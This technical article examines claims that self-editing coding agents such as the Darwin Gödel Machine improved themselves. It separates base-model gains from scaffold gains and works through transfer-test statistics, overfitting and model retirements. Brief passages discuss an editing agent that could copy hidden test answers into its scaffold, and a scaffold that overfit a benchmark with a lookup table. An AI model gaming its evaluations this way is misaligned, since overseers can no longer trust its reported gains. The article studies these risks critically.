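# Base model swaps and cross-model transfer tests in claims that AI agents improved themselves

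## Agents, base models and the claim of self-improvement

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act on a computer, for example by running commands, editing files or looking things up. Coding agents write and repair programs. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups built coding agents that rewrite part of their own software, test the new version on a set of programming tasks and keep the versions that do well. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that one such agent went from solving 20% of its tasks to solving 50%. Such results are usually called self-improvement, but whether that term is accurate depends on which part of the agent changed.

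An AI agent has two parts. The *base model* is the trained language model, including its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to a text. The *scaffold* is everything around the base model: prompts, tools, memory and control code. Many papers from 2026 use "harness" to mean the same thing as scaffold.

### One task, step by step

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex handles a small request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces the project. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a note of the current folder and, at the end, the user's request. It then makes a model call, which means it sends the prompt to the base model.

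The model returns text. Here the text is a tool call, which names a tool (the command shell) and gives the command that prints the README. The model cannot run the command itself, so the scaffold runs it, adds the file's contents to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times for one request. It stops when the model returns an ordinary message to the user, such as a note that a diagram is now in the file, instead of another tool call. By then the scaffold has made the edits specified in the model's tool calls, and the edited file is the main result.

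The base model takes in text and puts out text, and carries nothing over from one call to the next. Anything it seems to remember is text that the scaffold has put back into the prompt. The scaffold also determines which commands are available, when the agent stops, and what to cut when the conversation gets too long for the model. Changing any of this changes how the agent behaves, even though the model's weights stay the same.

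Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of the field, accordingly define an agent as a pair, model weights and scaffold, and sort the literature by which of the two gets the update. The score of an agent depends on both as well. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, define it as the average reward over a set of tasks, which for pass-or-fail tasks is simply the share solved. They write it as a function of the scaffold alone, since the model never changes within any of their comparisons. Where the model might change it has to go back into the notation, and the score becomes

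S(model, scaffold),

always for a stated set of tasks.

### Three sets of tasks

Three benchmarks supply most of the scores. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects, screened by professional developers. An agent solves an issue when its change to the code passes tests that it never saw. Polyglot has 225 hard exercises in six programming languages from the teaching site Exercism, according to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*. Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line tasks, such as compiling a program or training a model. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as having a written instruction, an isolated computing environment, a set of tests and a reference solution.

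The scaffold can matter enormously on such tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, an earlier and easier selection of the same kind of issue, OpenAI noted that one and the same model, GPT-4, scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one. The research group Epoch AI had a milder version of this experience with its own tests. In February 2026, as Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records, it upgraded its scaffold, its computing environments and its limits on text length, ran key models again and got significantly higher scores. (Three things changed at once there, so nobody can say how much of the rise the scaffold produced.)

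An agent that moves to a newer base model may score higher on SWE-bench Verified partly because the model memorized answers in training, whatever the agent's scaffold does. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark in early 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Of 138 tasks that a strong model did not reliably solve, 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. The newer models had also evidently been trained on some of the answers. In one task, a username check wrongly accepts a name ending in a line break, and the fix replaces the last symbol of a search pattern. Given only the task's identifier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the corrected pattern and the line numbers of the change.

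### One cycle of an improvement run

An *improvement run* is a repeated cycle in which a system proposes changes to a scaffold, tests them on tasks, and keeps or drops them. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a useful example because its parts are simple. The run starts from a *seed scaffold*, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues deliberately kept minimal. The seed gives the base model one tool that runs shell commands and another that views or overwrites entire files. The run also keeps an *archive* of scaffolds and their scores, which at first holds only the seed.

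Each cycle begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. The choice is a weighted lottery. If a scaffold has solved a share α of its tasks and already has n working children, its weight is

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

The first factor gives more weight to scaffolds with high scores, and the second to scaffolds that the run has not explored much. In an archive of three, a scaffold at 50% with no children has weight 0.5, another at 50% with four children has 0.1, and one at 20% with no children has about 0.05. Their chances of selection are roughly 77%, 15% and 7%. The weakest scaffold can still be selected, which is intentional.

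A language model then receives the log of a task that the parent failed, together with the parent's code, its attempted fix, the hidden tests and the test results. The model returns one proposed improvement, written like a feature request to a programmer. The prompt requires the proposal to be generally useful rather than specific to one project. Showing the model the hidden tests is a risk, since an edit could put the answers into the scaffold. Zhang, Hu and colleagues checked logs and edits by hand and found no such case.

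The parent then receives the proposal as an ordinary coding task, except that the code to change is its own scaffold. This step is why the process is called self-improvement, although the base model that writes the edits need not be the one that later does the test tasks. One edit from the run let the file tool show selected lines and replace a single passage, so the agent no longer had to rewrite a whole file to change one word.

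Each new scaffold is tested in stages to save money. It is first tested on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench Verified, a scaffold that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive is tested on another 140. The run then adds the scaffold and its score to the archive, provided that it compiles and can still edit a codebase, even if it scores worse than its parent. The best scaffold's line of descent depended on this rule, because scores along it twice fell below a parent's before rising again. The run produced 80 new scaffolds over about two weeks, at an estimated cost of $22,000. The best of them is called the *evolved scaffold* here.

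DarwinX, another system, built at Salesforce (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), keeps its archive as a tree and is stricter about which agents can become parents. A child must gain more than it loses across the tasks, and its losses on what its parent could do must stay under a small tolerance. It must then pass a second round of tests, so that one lucky result does not steer the search.

Running the cycle does not prove that the agent improved, however strict the selection. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-evolution" for the process and "self-improvement" for a gain that a comparison has established. A claim of self-improvement therefore requires deciding what to compare with what.

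### Why researchers freeze the base model

In nearly all of this work the base model is *frozen*, meaning its weights stay the same throughout and only the scaffold changes. This is partly for convenience. Zhang, Hu and colleagues left retraining models for later because it takes so much computing, and Wei and colleagues point out that researchers can edit a scaffold even when the company that owns the model sells access to it but keeps the weights private.

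But freezing is also an experimental control. With the model held fixed, the gain from a run is

S(M, evolved scaffold) − S(M, seed scaffold),

with the same M in both terms. If the tasks and the other test conditions are the same too, only the scaffold differs, and the gain belongs to it. Zhang, Dai and colleagues are explicit about this: because the weights never move, they write, every gain they report is "a statement about the harness alone". Their main result on Terminal-Bench 2.1 follows the rule. With GPT-5.5 as base model, Salesforce's own agent rose from 75.5% with the seed scaffold to 83.2% with the evolved one, a gain of 7.7 points. They also report 84.7% with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone who subtracted 75.5 from that figure would get a gain of 9.2 points and would be crediting the scaffold with some of the new model's work. They do not do this.

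Even the matched pair from Zhang, Dai and colleagues differs in reasoning effort, a setting for how much text the model generates before it answers. The seed ran at the model's default effort, and the evolved scaffold ran at "high". They counter that a different scaffold, Terminus 2, reached only 78.0% with GPT-5.5 at a still higher setting. That result makes it unlikely that effort explains the whole gain, but it doesn't show what the seed would have scored at "high".

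A controlled comparison shows that the gain came from the scaffold, but not what kind of gain it is. Ding and colleagues describe a run on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, with a very small base model. The scaffold grew from 66 to 503 lines of code and solved every task used in the search, but it had stopped calling the model. It had become a fixed program with a table of where tomatoes and soap are likely to be, so S(model, scaffold) no longer depended on the model. Across the 21 experiments with a statistically significant gain, Ding and colleagues attributed an average of 54% of the gain to overfitting, meaning tricks that work only on that benchmark, and 14% to extra computing per task.

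### Two problems

Suppose now that the base model does change somewhere between the first score and the last. Its contribution can then pass for the scaffold's. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, print a table of Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores that happens to show how complete the disguise can be:

| Base model | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Terminus 2 | 84.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Terminus 2 | 89.9% |
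| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Terminus 2 | 84.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek Harness | 89.9% |

The upper pair changes the model and keeps the scaffold, while the lower pair changes the scaffold and keeps the model. Both rise by 5.6 points, which is five tasks out of 89. The GPT scores come from public reports and the DeepSeek scores from Xia and colleagues' own runs, so the exact match is a coincidence, and the argument doesn't depend on it. A reader told only that an agent had gone from 84.3% to 89.9% could not tell whether the model or the scaffold had changed. If both had changed, the reader could not work out from those two scores alone how much each contributed.

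Keeping the model frozen avoids that confusion, but the scaffold may then suit only that model. This is likely because every edit in the improvement run responds to that model's mistakes and is kept because it helped that model. A rule that stops a model from declaring its work finished too early helps a lot if the model tends to do that, but it won't help a model without the habit and may slow it down. Human engineers also tune scaffolds to models. Bolin mentions that Codex ships with separate instructions for particular models.

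Evidence is mixed on whether the gains from an evolved scaffold transfer to other base models. *VERSE* (2026) reports an average gain close to zero when ten evolved scaffolds were moved unchanged to two other base models. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a scaffold evolved with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.0% to 73.8%. So the gain on one model, S(M₁, evolved) − S(M₁, seed), does not settle the size or even the sign of the gain on another, S(M₂, evolved) − S(M₂, seed). Measuring the second gain requires running both scaffolds on the second model. This matters in practice because base models are replaced quickly. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra all appear in the same table by Xia and colleagues, and a scaffold that helps only the first of them loses its value as soon as its users move to the next.

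## How the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents were moved to other models

After the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvement runs, Zhang and colleagues tried the evolved scaffolds on base models other than the ones that had solved the tasks during the search. This is a *transfer test*, which runs the seed and evolved scaffolds unchanged on another model. The *source model* is the one that did the test tasks during the improvement run, and the *target model* is the one that receives the scaffold afterwards. The *transferred gain* is the evolved scaffold's score minus the seed's, both measured on the target model.

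Zhang and colleagues ran four transfer tests, two on SWE-bench Verified and two on Polyglot, and concluded from all four that the gains were general. The SWE-bench scores support that conclusion, but the Polyglot scores add almost no support.

### The two runs

The SWE-bench and Polyglot runs each went through 80 iterations of the cycle described in the previous section, starting from the same bare seed with its shell tool and whole-file editor. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted the test tasks on SWE-bench, and OpenAI's o3-mini attempted those on Polyglot. In both runs, OpenAI's o1 read the logs of failed tasks and proposed what to change in the scaffold, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes. Testing one scaffold on 60 tasks cost about $350 with Claude on SWE-bench and about $5 with o3-mini on Polyglot.

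The SWE-bench run produced the rise from 20.0% to 50.0% mentioned earlier. On Polyglot, o3-mini's score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that the search used for scoring. Zhang and colleagues then ran the original and evolved scaffolds on the full benchmark, where the rise was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Nearly a third of the Polyglot gain disappeared on the larger set of tasks. Some shrinkage is normal, because the scaffold that scores best out of 80 on a small set of tasks owes its score partly to luck and may also suit those particular tasks. The SWE-bench run was not checked on a larger set, so its 50.0% is probably slightly too high. Transferred gains are less affected, because nobody chose the scaffold for its score on the target model.

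### The transfer scores and their uncertainty

A score from 200 tasks is only an estimate, and so is the difference between two such scores. If an agent solves a share p of n tasks, the variance of that share is roughly p(1 − p)/n. For a difference between two scores the variances add up, and a rough 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. With o3-mini on SWE-bench, the seed solved 23.0% and the evolved scaffold 33.0%, so the standard error of the gain is

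√(0.23 × 0.77/200 + 0.33 × 0.67/200) ≈ 0.045,

or 4.5 percentage points. The gain of 10.0 points therefore has an interval from about 1 to 19. The same calculation for every pair gives this table, in which the first row for each benchmark is the source model:

| Benchmark | Base model | Seed | Evolved | Gain in points | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 200 tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (source) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 | 21 to 39 |
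| SWE-bench, 200 tasks | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 | 1 to 19 |
| SWE-bench, 200 tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 | 32 to 49 |
| Polyglot, full | o3-mini (source) | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 | 9 to 24 |
| Polyglot, full | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 | −7 to 10 |
| Polyglot, full | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 | −8 to 10 |

The interval in the first row assumes that the seed's 20.0% comes from 200 tasks. Under the staging rules, testing stops after 60 tasks for a scaffold that scores 20%. If that happened with the seed, the interval widens to about 18 to 42, which is still far from zero.

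The table's Polyglot task counts are based on the assumption that the agents were tested on all 225 tasks in the benchmark. The appendix to *Darwin Gödel Machine* lists only the tasks used in the search, but the percentages fit 225 well: 14.2% is 32 tasks, 30.7% is 69, 32.0% is 72, 33.3% is 75, 35.6% is 80, and 36.8% is within a tenth of a point of 83. If so, the evolved scaffold solved three more tasks than the seed with both Claude 3.5 Sonnet (75 versus 72) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (83 versus 80).

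These intervals treat the two scores in each row as if they came from separate sets of tasks. A task-by-task comparison would usually be more precise, and could be made from the model logs that Zhang and colleagues put online. But a net change of three tasks in 225 would not be convincing under any reasonable method.

The intervals also leave out chance differences between runs of the search. Zhang and colleagues repeated the Polyglot run, and the final scores of three runs averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the search reaches similar scores each time. But they tested transfer with only one evolved scaffold per benchmark. Another run could reach the same score through different edits, and those might carry over better or worse.

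### The claim that the gains are general

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements "generalize across FMs, rather than being tightly coupled to the specific FM" used in the run. (FM, or foundation model, is their term for the base model.) In the main text they base this conclusion on the SWE-bench and Polyglot results together, and they repeat it word for word in an appendix about Polyglot alone. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a web page by Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that developed the system with a university laboratory, makes the stronger claim that the improvements are "fundamental and broadly transferable, not merely adaptations overfit to its model or task". It gives the SWE-bench scaffold as its example.

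The claim is reasonable for that scaffold. Both target models gained, and neither interval includes zero, though the one for o3-mini only narrowly excludes it. The o3-mini result is probably more informative, because o3-mini comes from another company, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the direct successor of the source model and may behave much like it. The gain for o3-mini was a third of the source model's, which would not have happened if the scaffold consisted only of tricks that work for Claude.

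The results on Polyglot are quite different. The evolved scaffold raised o3-mini's score by 16.5 points and each Claude model's by a little over one point. The gain for o3-mini was 15.2 points larger than for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a rough interval from 4 to 27, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. These are roughly the results that a scaffold tightly coupled to its source model would produce. At best, they show that the evolved scaffold did not greatly lower the other models' scores.

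The Polyglot result is also odd. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the edits in that run, but they helped o3-mini a good deal and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly at all. This makes sense if edits mainly help the model whose failures they respond to, because the logs that o1 read came from o3-mini's failed attempts.

Zhang and colleagues also cite the transfer results as evidence that no edit copied answers from the hidden tests into the scaffold. Moving a scaffold to another model cannot rule out such copying if the tasks stay the same, because the stored answers would help the new model just as much. Their manual inspection of the logs and edits is better evidence. A separate experiment is too, because a scaffold evolved only on Python tasks also did well in other programming languages, though this tested transfer between tasks, not models.

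### A stronger model at the same low score

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain of 40.5 points, the largest in the table, starts from a surprisingly low baseline. With the seed scaffold, the model solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, one percentage point less than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yet Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* described the new model as particularly improved in coding and as the new leader on SWE-bench Verified.

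A one-point difference on 200 tasks is too small to be meaningful, but the newer model's failure to do better needs explaining. With the seed agent, three models of different ages and from two companies solved 19.0%, 20.0% and 23.0% of the tasks. When models this different perform so similarly, something other than the model is probably limiting their scores.

Anthropic reports in *Raising the bar on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% of the full benchmark with a short prompt, a shell tool and an edit tool. The Darwin Gödel Machine's seed agent had the same components but scored 20.0% with the same model. In both scaffolds, the shell tool's instructions tell the model how to handle escaping, that it has no internet access and that it should run long commands in the background.

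The seed agent looks a lot like Anthropic's simple scaffold without its string-replacement command. To change one line with the seed's edit tool, a model has to send back the entire file, which can run to thousands of lines in a large project, and it may drop or alter something in any line it copies. Anthropic had tried several ways of specifying edits and found string replacement the most reliable. The model gives the old text and the new text, and the tool makes the change only if the old text occurs exactly once in the file. Otherwise the model gets an error message and can try again.

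A model could get around this by editing files through the shell, and the seed's instructions suggest a shell command for viewing a range of lines. Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the seed this basic so that any improvement would be easy to see. That is a fair choice for a demonstration, but it means the gains have to be judged against a low starting point.

Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, a compilation of Anthropic's announced results, reports 63.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but warns that Anthropic had changed its method since the earlier model. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* reports a similar 65.4% for a hand-built agent that copied the architecture in Anthropic's post and added o1 to combine several solutions. Zhang and colleagues report 51.0% for OpenHands, a hand-built open-source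 agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same 200 tasks they used for their own agent. OpenHands also descends from Anthropic's scaffold. Ganhotra (2024), in *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, found that it had kept Anthropic's prompt unchanged and added a system message.

| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Seed of the Darwin Gödel Machine | 20.0% | 19.0% |
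| Evolved scaffold | 50.0% | 59.5% |
| Anthropic's own scaffold | 49% | 63.7% |
| Other hand-built scaffold | 51.0% (OpenHands) | 65.4% (Augment Code) |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Anthropic and Augment Code report scores on the full benchmark, while the 200 tasks come from only three of its 12 projects, with 153 from the web framework Django. But OpenHands scored 53.0% on the full benchmark and 51.0% on the 200 tasks, so the smaller set does not seem much harder. Anthropic's scaffold for Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had a planning tool, which Augment Code had to reconstruct because Anthropic had not published it.

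Even with generous allowances for all this, the pattern is hard to miss. With both Claude models, the evolved scaffold ends up about where a fairly simple hand-built scaffold already was. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the seed was 44.7 points below Anthropic's own result for it, and the evolved scaffold made up 40.5 of them. So the repair of a poor seed could account for the entire gain. (The uncertainty of the 59.5% is about seven points either way, so nobody should conclude that the evolved scaffold is worse than Anthropic's.)

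The weak-seed explanation also partly fits the Polyglot results. Zhang and colleagues point out that Polyglot mostly involves writing a solution from scratch in a single file. Overwriting a whole file works well for that, so the seed should hurt much less. With the seed, the Claude models score in the expected order, 32.0% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35.6% for the newer model, and the evolved scaffold adds almost nothing. However, o3-mini scored only 14.2% with the seed, and the evolved scaffold raised it to 30.7%, slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score with the seed. It is less clear why o3-mini did so poorly with the seed, since the whole-file tool is an unlikely cause here.

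The gains are still real. The system found the fault in its seed from the logs, without a person pointing it out, and a better edit tool is a general improvement in the sense that many models can use it. But the 40.5-point gain is weak evidence that the run discovered something a competent engineer would not have included at the start.

### Which changes would help any model

The code changes behind the best SWE-bench scaffold give a more direct view. Zhang and colleagues print six of them:

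1. The scaffold checks that a proposed fix is not empty and changes more than test files. If the check fails, the model tries again, up to three attempts in all.
2. The edit tool can show a range of lines.
3. The edit tool replaces a passage of text, and the command that overwrote whole files disappears.
4. When a conversation outgrows the model's limit, the scaffold summarizes the older part and carries on.
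5. The model produces up to three candidate fixes, the scaffold runs existing tests on each, and a language model helps choose among them.
6. Later attempts can see the earlier fixes and their test results, and the scaffold asks a model to choose only when the best test scores are tied.

The third edit reproduces Anthropic's tool almost exactly, including the names of its two inputs, `old_str` and `new_str`, and the rule that the old text must occur exactly once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the edit, may well have learned the format in training.

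The scaffold that first had this edit scored 40.5% with the source model. By then the run had gained 20.5 of its eventual 30 points, about two thirds, with a check for empty fixes and a usable file editor. The editor's design mattered a great deal, as another scaffold in the archive that kept the old overwrite command and added line and token editing as options scored 23.3%. Two simpler versions of the search were also run. One always modified the current best scaffold and finished at 39.7%, and the other had the seed agent write all the edits and finished at 39.0%. Both scores are close to the main run's score after its third edit, but they do not show on their own that these searches found the same tool.

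Nobody has measured this proportion for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but if it were the same, the first three edits would account for about 28 points of its 40.5-point gain. Together with the comparison to Anthropic's scaffold, this suggests that somewhere between two thirds and all of the gain came from repairing the seed agent.

Whether each of the six changes helps a model that had no part in the run should depend on the model and the task. The check for empty fixes takes little compute and is unlikely to do harm, but it matters only for models that submit empty fixes. Viewing selected lines should help nearly any model work with long files, if only by saving space in the prompt. Summarizing old messages matters only on tasks that exceed the model's context limit, and newer models with higher limits would need it less often.

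Not all coding agents edit files by string replacement. The programmer Willison (2026) notes that Claude's edit tool uses search and replace, whereas OpenAI's Codex applies changes in a patch format that OpenAI has trained its models to use well. He asks whether scaffolds should carry several edit tools and pick the one that suits the model. He was writing about much later models than o3-mini, so this only hints that string replacement suited o3-mini less well, but that would fit the SWE-bench results, where the same evolved tool came with gains of 30 and 40 points for two Claude models and 10 for o3-mini.

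Making several attempts and then choosing one is the change most likely to help any model. This requires only that the model sometimes succeeds where it failed before, and that the tests or the judging model can separate good fixes from bad ones. Augment Code's engineers used the same idea in their hand-built agent. However, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their better scaffolds are more expensive to run than the seed, so part of the gain from the fifth and sixth edits comes from using more computing on each task.

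The Polyglot results are a reason for caution even here. The scaffold evolved in that run also makes up to three attempts, runs tests after each and passes a report of the results to the next. Its edit tool gained string replacement, line insertion and an undo command. These improvements look general, but each Claude model solved only three more tasks with them. Perhaps those models already ran tests and corrected their mistakes within a single attempt, and so gained little from the scaffold.

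Zhang and colleagues moved only the seed and the best scaffold to other models. The archive also contains the SWE-bench scaffold as it stood after the third edit, with the new editor but without the multiple candidates. A fairly small experiment, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet in that scaffold on the same 200 tasks, would show how much of the 40.5 points came from repairing the file editor and how much from later changes.

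## Finding every model and every model change in a run

Anyone who makes or judges a claim of self-improvement should begin by listing the base models in the run, which usually has more of them than the headline suggests. The *solver model* does the test tasks, and the *editor model* writes the changes to the scaffold. Other models may read the logs of failed tasks, choose among candidate answers, or act as sub-agents, which the main agent calls to do part of a job. Each role needs its own entry with the exact model version, settings, serving platform, and dates of the first and last calls.

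### Three systems, role by role

Two other systems are closely related to the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Darwin Gödel Machine's code but changes how the run picks parents, so that a scaffold ranks high if its descendants do well, even if its own score is modest. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, in which the best agent so far edits its own code to produce the next one.

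| Run | Solver model | Editor model | Other roles | Some stated settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | Failure analyst: o1. Judge of tied fixes: not named | Temperature 1.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | Failure analyst: o1 | Temperature 1.0 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Failure analyst: not named | One hour per agent run |
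| Huxley-Gödel Machine, Polyglot | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3-Coder-480B, compressed | Failure analyst: not named | One hour per agent run |
| SICA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (v2) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (v2) | Reasoning sub-agent: o3-mini. Overseer: not named | 300 seconds and $10 per problem |

(Temperature controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. At 1.0, the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.)

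Version names also need some care. "Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New)" and "Sonnet 3.5 (v2)" are informal names for the same model, which Anthropic's API lists as `claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022`. The date in the API name distinguishes it from the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024.

The unnamed judge in the first row is a more serious gap. The run's fifth edit added the judge to the scaffold. The code printed by Zhang and colleagues calls the judge with the problem, the candidate fixes and their test reports, but no model name, so the model must be set elsewhere in the code. By contrast, the summarizer from the fourth edit takes the solver's model as an input, so changing the solver's model also changes the summarizer's.

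In the transfer tests in the previous section, moving the evolved scaffold to o3-mini may have left the old judge in place, in which case another model contributed to the 33.0% score. The effect is probably small because the judge acts only on ties, and checking the released code should confirm whether the judge changed. But an improvement run can create new model roles, so the list has to cover the evolved scaffold as well as the seed.

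The entries for the Huxley-Gödel Machine have gaps too. Its code descends from a system in which o1 diagnosed the failures, but Wang and colleagues name models only for writing the edits and doing the tasks. For Polyglot, they name Qwen3-Coder-480B as the editor in the main text and add in an appendix that they used a *quantized* version, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Quantization can change a model's answers, so it belongs in the version column.

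A list of the models in a run does not show how much of the work each one did. When Robeyns and colleagues tested SICA on a set of mathematics and science questions, they found that in many runs the main agent, which ran on Claude, merely passed the problem to the o3-mini sub-agent. SICA can also rewrite its own rules for delegating, so an edit could send more tasks to o3-mini and raise the score without anyone replacing a model. Counting the calls and tokens that go to each model, for both the seed and the evolved scaffold, would reveal such a shift.

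### Four ways the models can change

A *model swap* is any replacement of a base model. The easiest kind to handle is a planned upgrade, where somebody chooses a better or cheaper model and records the change. For example, Wang and colleagues compared their system with the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA. To save money, they reran both older systems with the same newer models as their own system, which were GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini on SWE-bench. Using the same models makes the three-way comparison fair, but readers can't compare the resulting Darwin Gödel Machine score directly with the one in the original paper.

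A forced swap happens when a provider retires a model. It is easy to notice because calls to the old model fail, but it may come at a bad time.

A provider can change the model behind a name without users noticing. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines providers that bill for one model and covertly serve another, and gives the example of a researcher whose findings become invalid as a result. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes how providers could cut costs by sending only a fraction of requests to an older release, a smaller model from the same family or a model from another family, which nobody could detect from a single response. If a provider starts serving a quantized version in the second week of a two-week run, the early and late scores in the archive are no longer comparable, even if the provider didn't intend to deceive anyone.

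The last kind of change keeps the model but alters its settings, such as reasoning effort, token limit or time limit. For a later run on the full SWE-bench Verified set, Wang and colleagues raised each agent's time limit from one hour to five and removed the seed's file-editing tool. They report both changes, which any comparison of the two runs has to account for. Time limits can have a large effect. Robeyns and colleagues believe that SICA's five-minute limit kept its first scores below what Claude 3.5 Sonnet could otherwise achieve, and that much of the early gain came from faster and cheaper file editing. Raising the limit might have produced some of that gain without any edits to the agent.

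With a time limit this tight, even the speed of the provider's servers acts as a setting. SICA picks its next editor by a utility that counts more than the score:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s),

with cost and time capped at their limits, and with the whole sum halved if the agent runs out of time. The seed took 130 seconds per problem on average. If the provider's servers became 30% slower, that would add 39 seconds and lower the utility by about 0.25 × 39/300 ≈ 0.033, before counting any extra timeouts. A drop of 6.5 percentage points in the benchmark score costs the same. So a slow week at the provider could decide which scaffold becomes the next parent.

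### Retired models and repeat runs

The original Darwin Gödel Machine run can no longer be repeated on Anthropic's own API because the company has retired the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the notice date as August 13, 2025 and the retirement date as October 28, a little over six months after Zhang and colleagues compared their agent with the best open-source one. The Polyglot run, whose edits Claude wrote, and SICA can't be repeated there either.

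The transfer tests have the same problem, because Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the target model with the 40.5-point gain, on February 19, 2026. The retirement also rules out the small experiment proposed at the end of the previous section, with the half-evolved scaffold, at least on this API.

Anthropic now recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement for both of these retired models. Repeating the SWE-bench experiment with that replacement would make the source and target the same model, so the experiment would no longer test transfer between models. The old settings may not work either, because requests that set the temperature have returned an error since the API version of October 21, 2026.

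Cloud companies that run Claude on their own platforms set their own retirement dates, so a model that Anthropic has withdrawn may still be available elsewhere. Anthropic withdrew the small model Claude 3 Haiku on April 20, 2026, while Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* scheduled its shutdown for August 23 and limited it to existing customers until then. Four extra months might be enough to finish a project that is nearly done. Anthropic has also committed to preserving the weights of old models and hopes to make them available again eventually. It lists the loss of access for comparative studies among the downsides of retiring models.

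For now, the best substitute is the model logs that Zhang and colleagues put online. Others can use them to reanalyze the run, but not to repeat it. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet becomes available again, the logs could also help check that the returned model behaves like the old one.

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. A two-week run fits within that period, but a project with several runs, a transfer test and a round of corrections may not. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly a year from the date in its name, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted fourteen months. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem. In the table above, only the Huxley-Gödel Machine's Polyglot run used such models for both solving and editing.

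### Version names and probe tasks

The first way to guard against an unnoticed model change is to request the model by a dated version name, where one exists, and save that name with every response. Anthropic's names included a date up to Claude Opus 4.5, as in `claude-opus-4-5-20251101`, but the names from Claude Opus 4.6 onward have none. An undated name may still refer to a fixed model, but it gives a later reader less to check, so recording the date of each call becomes more important.

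The agent's own code may also not show the model version. The SWE-bench scaffold sets its model to `CLAUDE_MODEL`, a label defined in another file, so the model can be swapped without editing the scaffold's main program. A model name, even a dated one, doesn't prove which model the provider served.

A more direct check is a probe, a fixed set of tasks that the operator reruns at intervals with the seed scaffold, in the same computing environment and with the same limits. The scaffold must be the seed, or at least one that never changes, because a rise in the current best scaffold's score could come from edits to that scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine's staged tests start with the same ten tasks every time, but they don't work as probes because each test involves a new scaffold.

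Suppose a run lasts 14 days. The operator picks 20 tasks that the seed solves some of the time, because tasks it always or never solves would probably not show a modest change. On the first day the seed makes ten fresh attempts at each task and succeeds in 104 of 200, or 52%. On each later day it makes five attempts per task. On day 8 it succeeds in 68 of 100.

The rise is 16 points, with a standard error of

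√(0.52 × 0.48/200 + 0.68 × 0.32/100) ≈ 0.059,

so it is 2.7 standard errors from zero. For a single comparison this would be clear evidence of a change, since the usual threshold is 1.96. But the operator makes 13 such comparisons during the run, and one of them could easily look unusual by chance. Dividing the 5% error rate by 13 raises the threshold to about 2.9, and the result falls just short.

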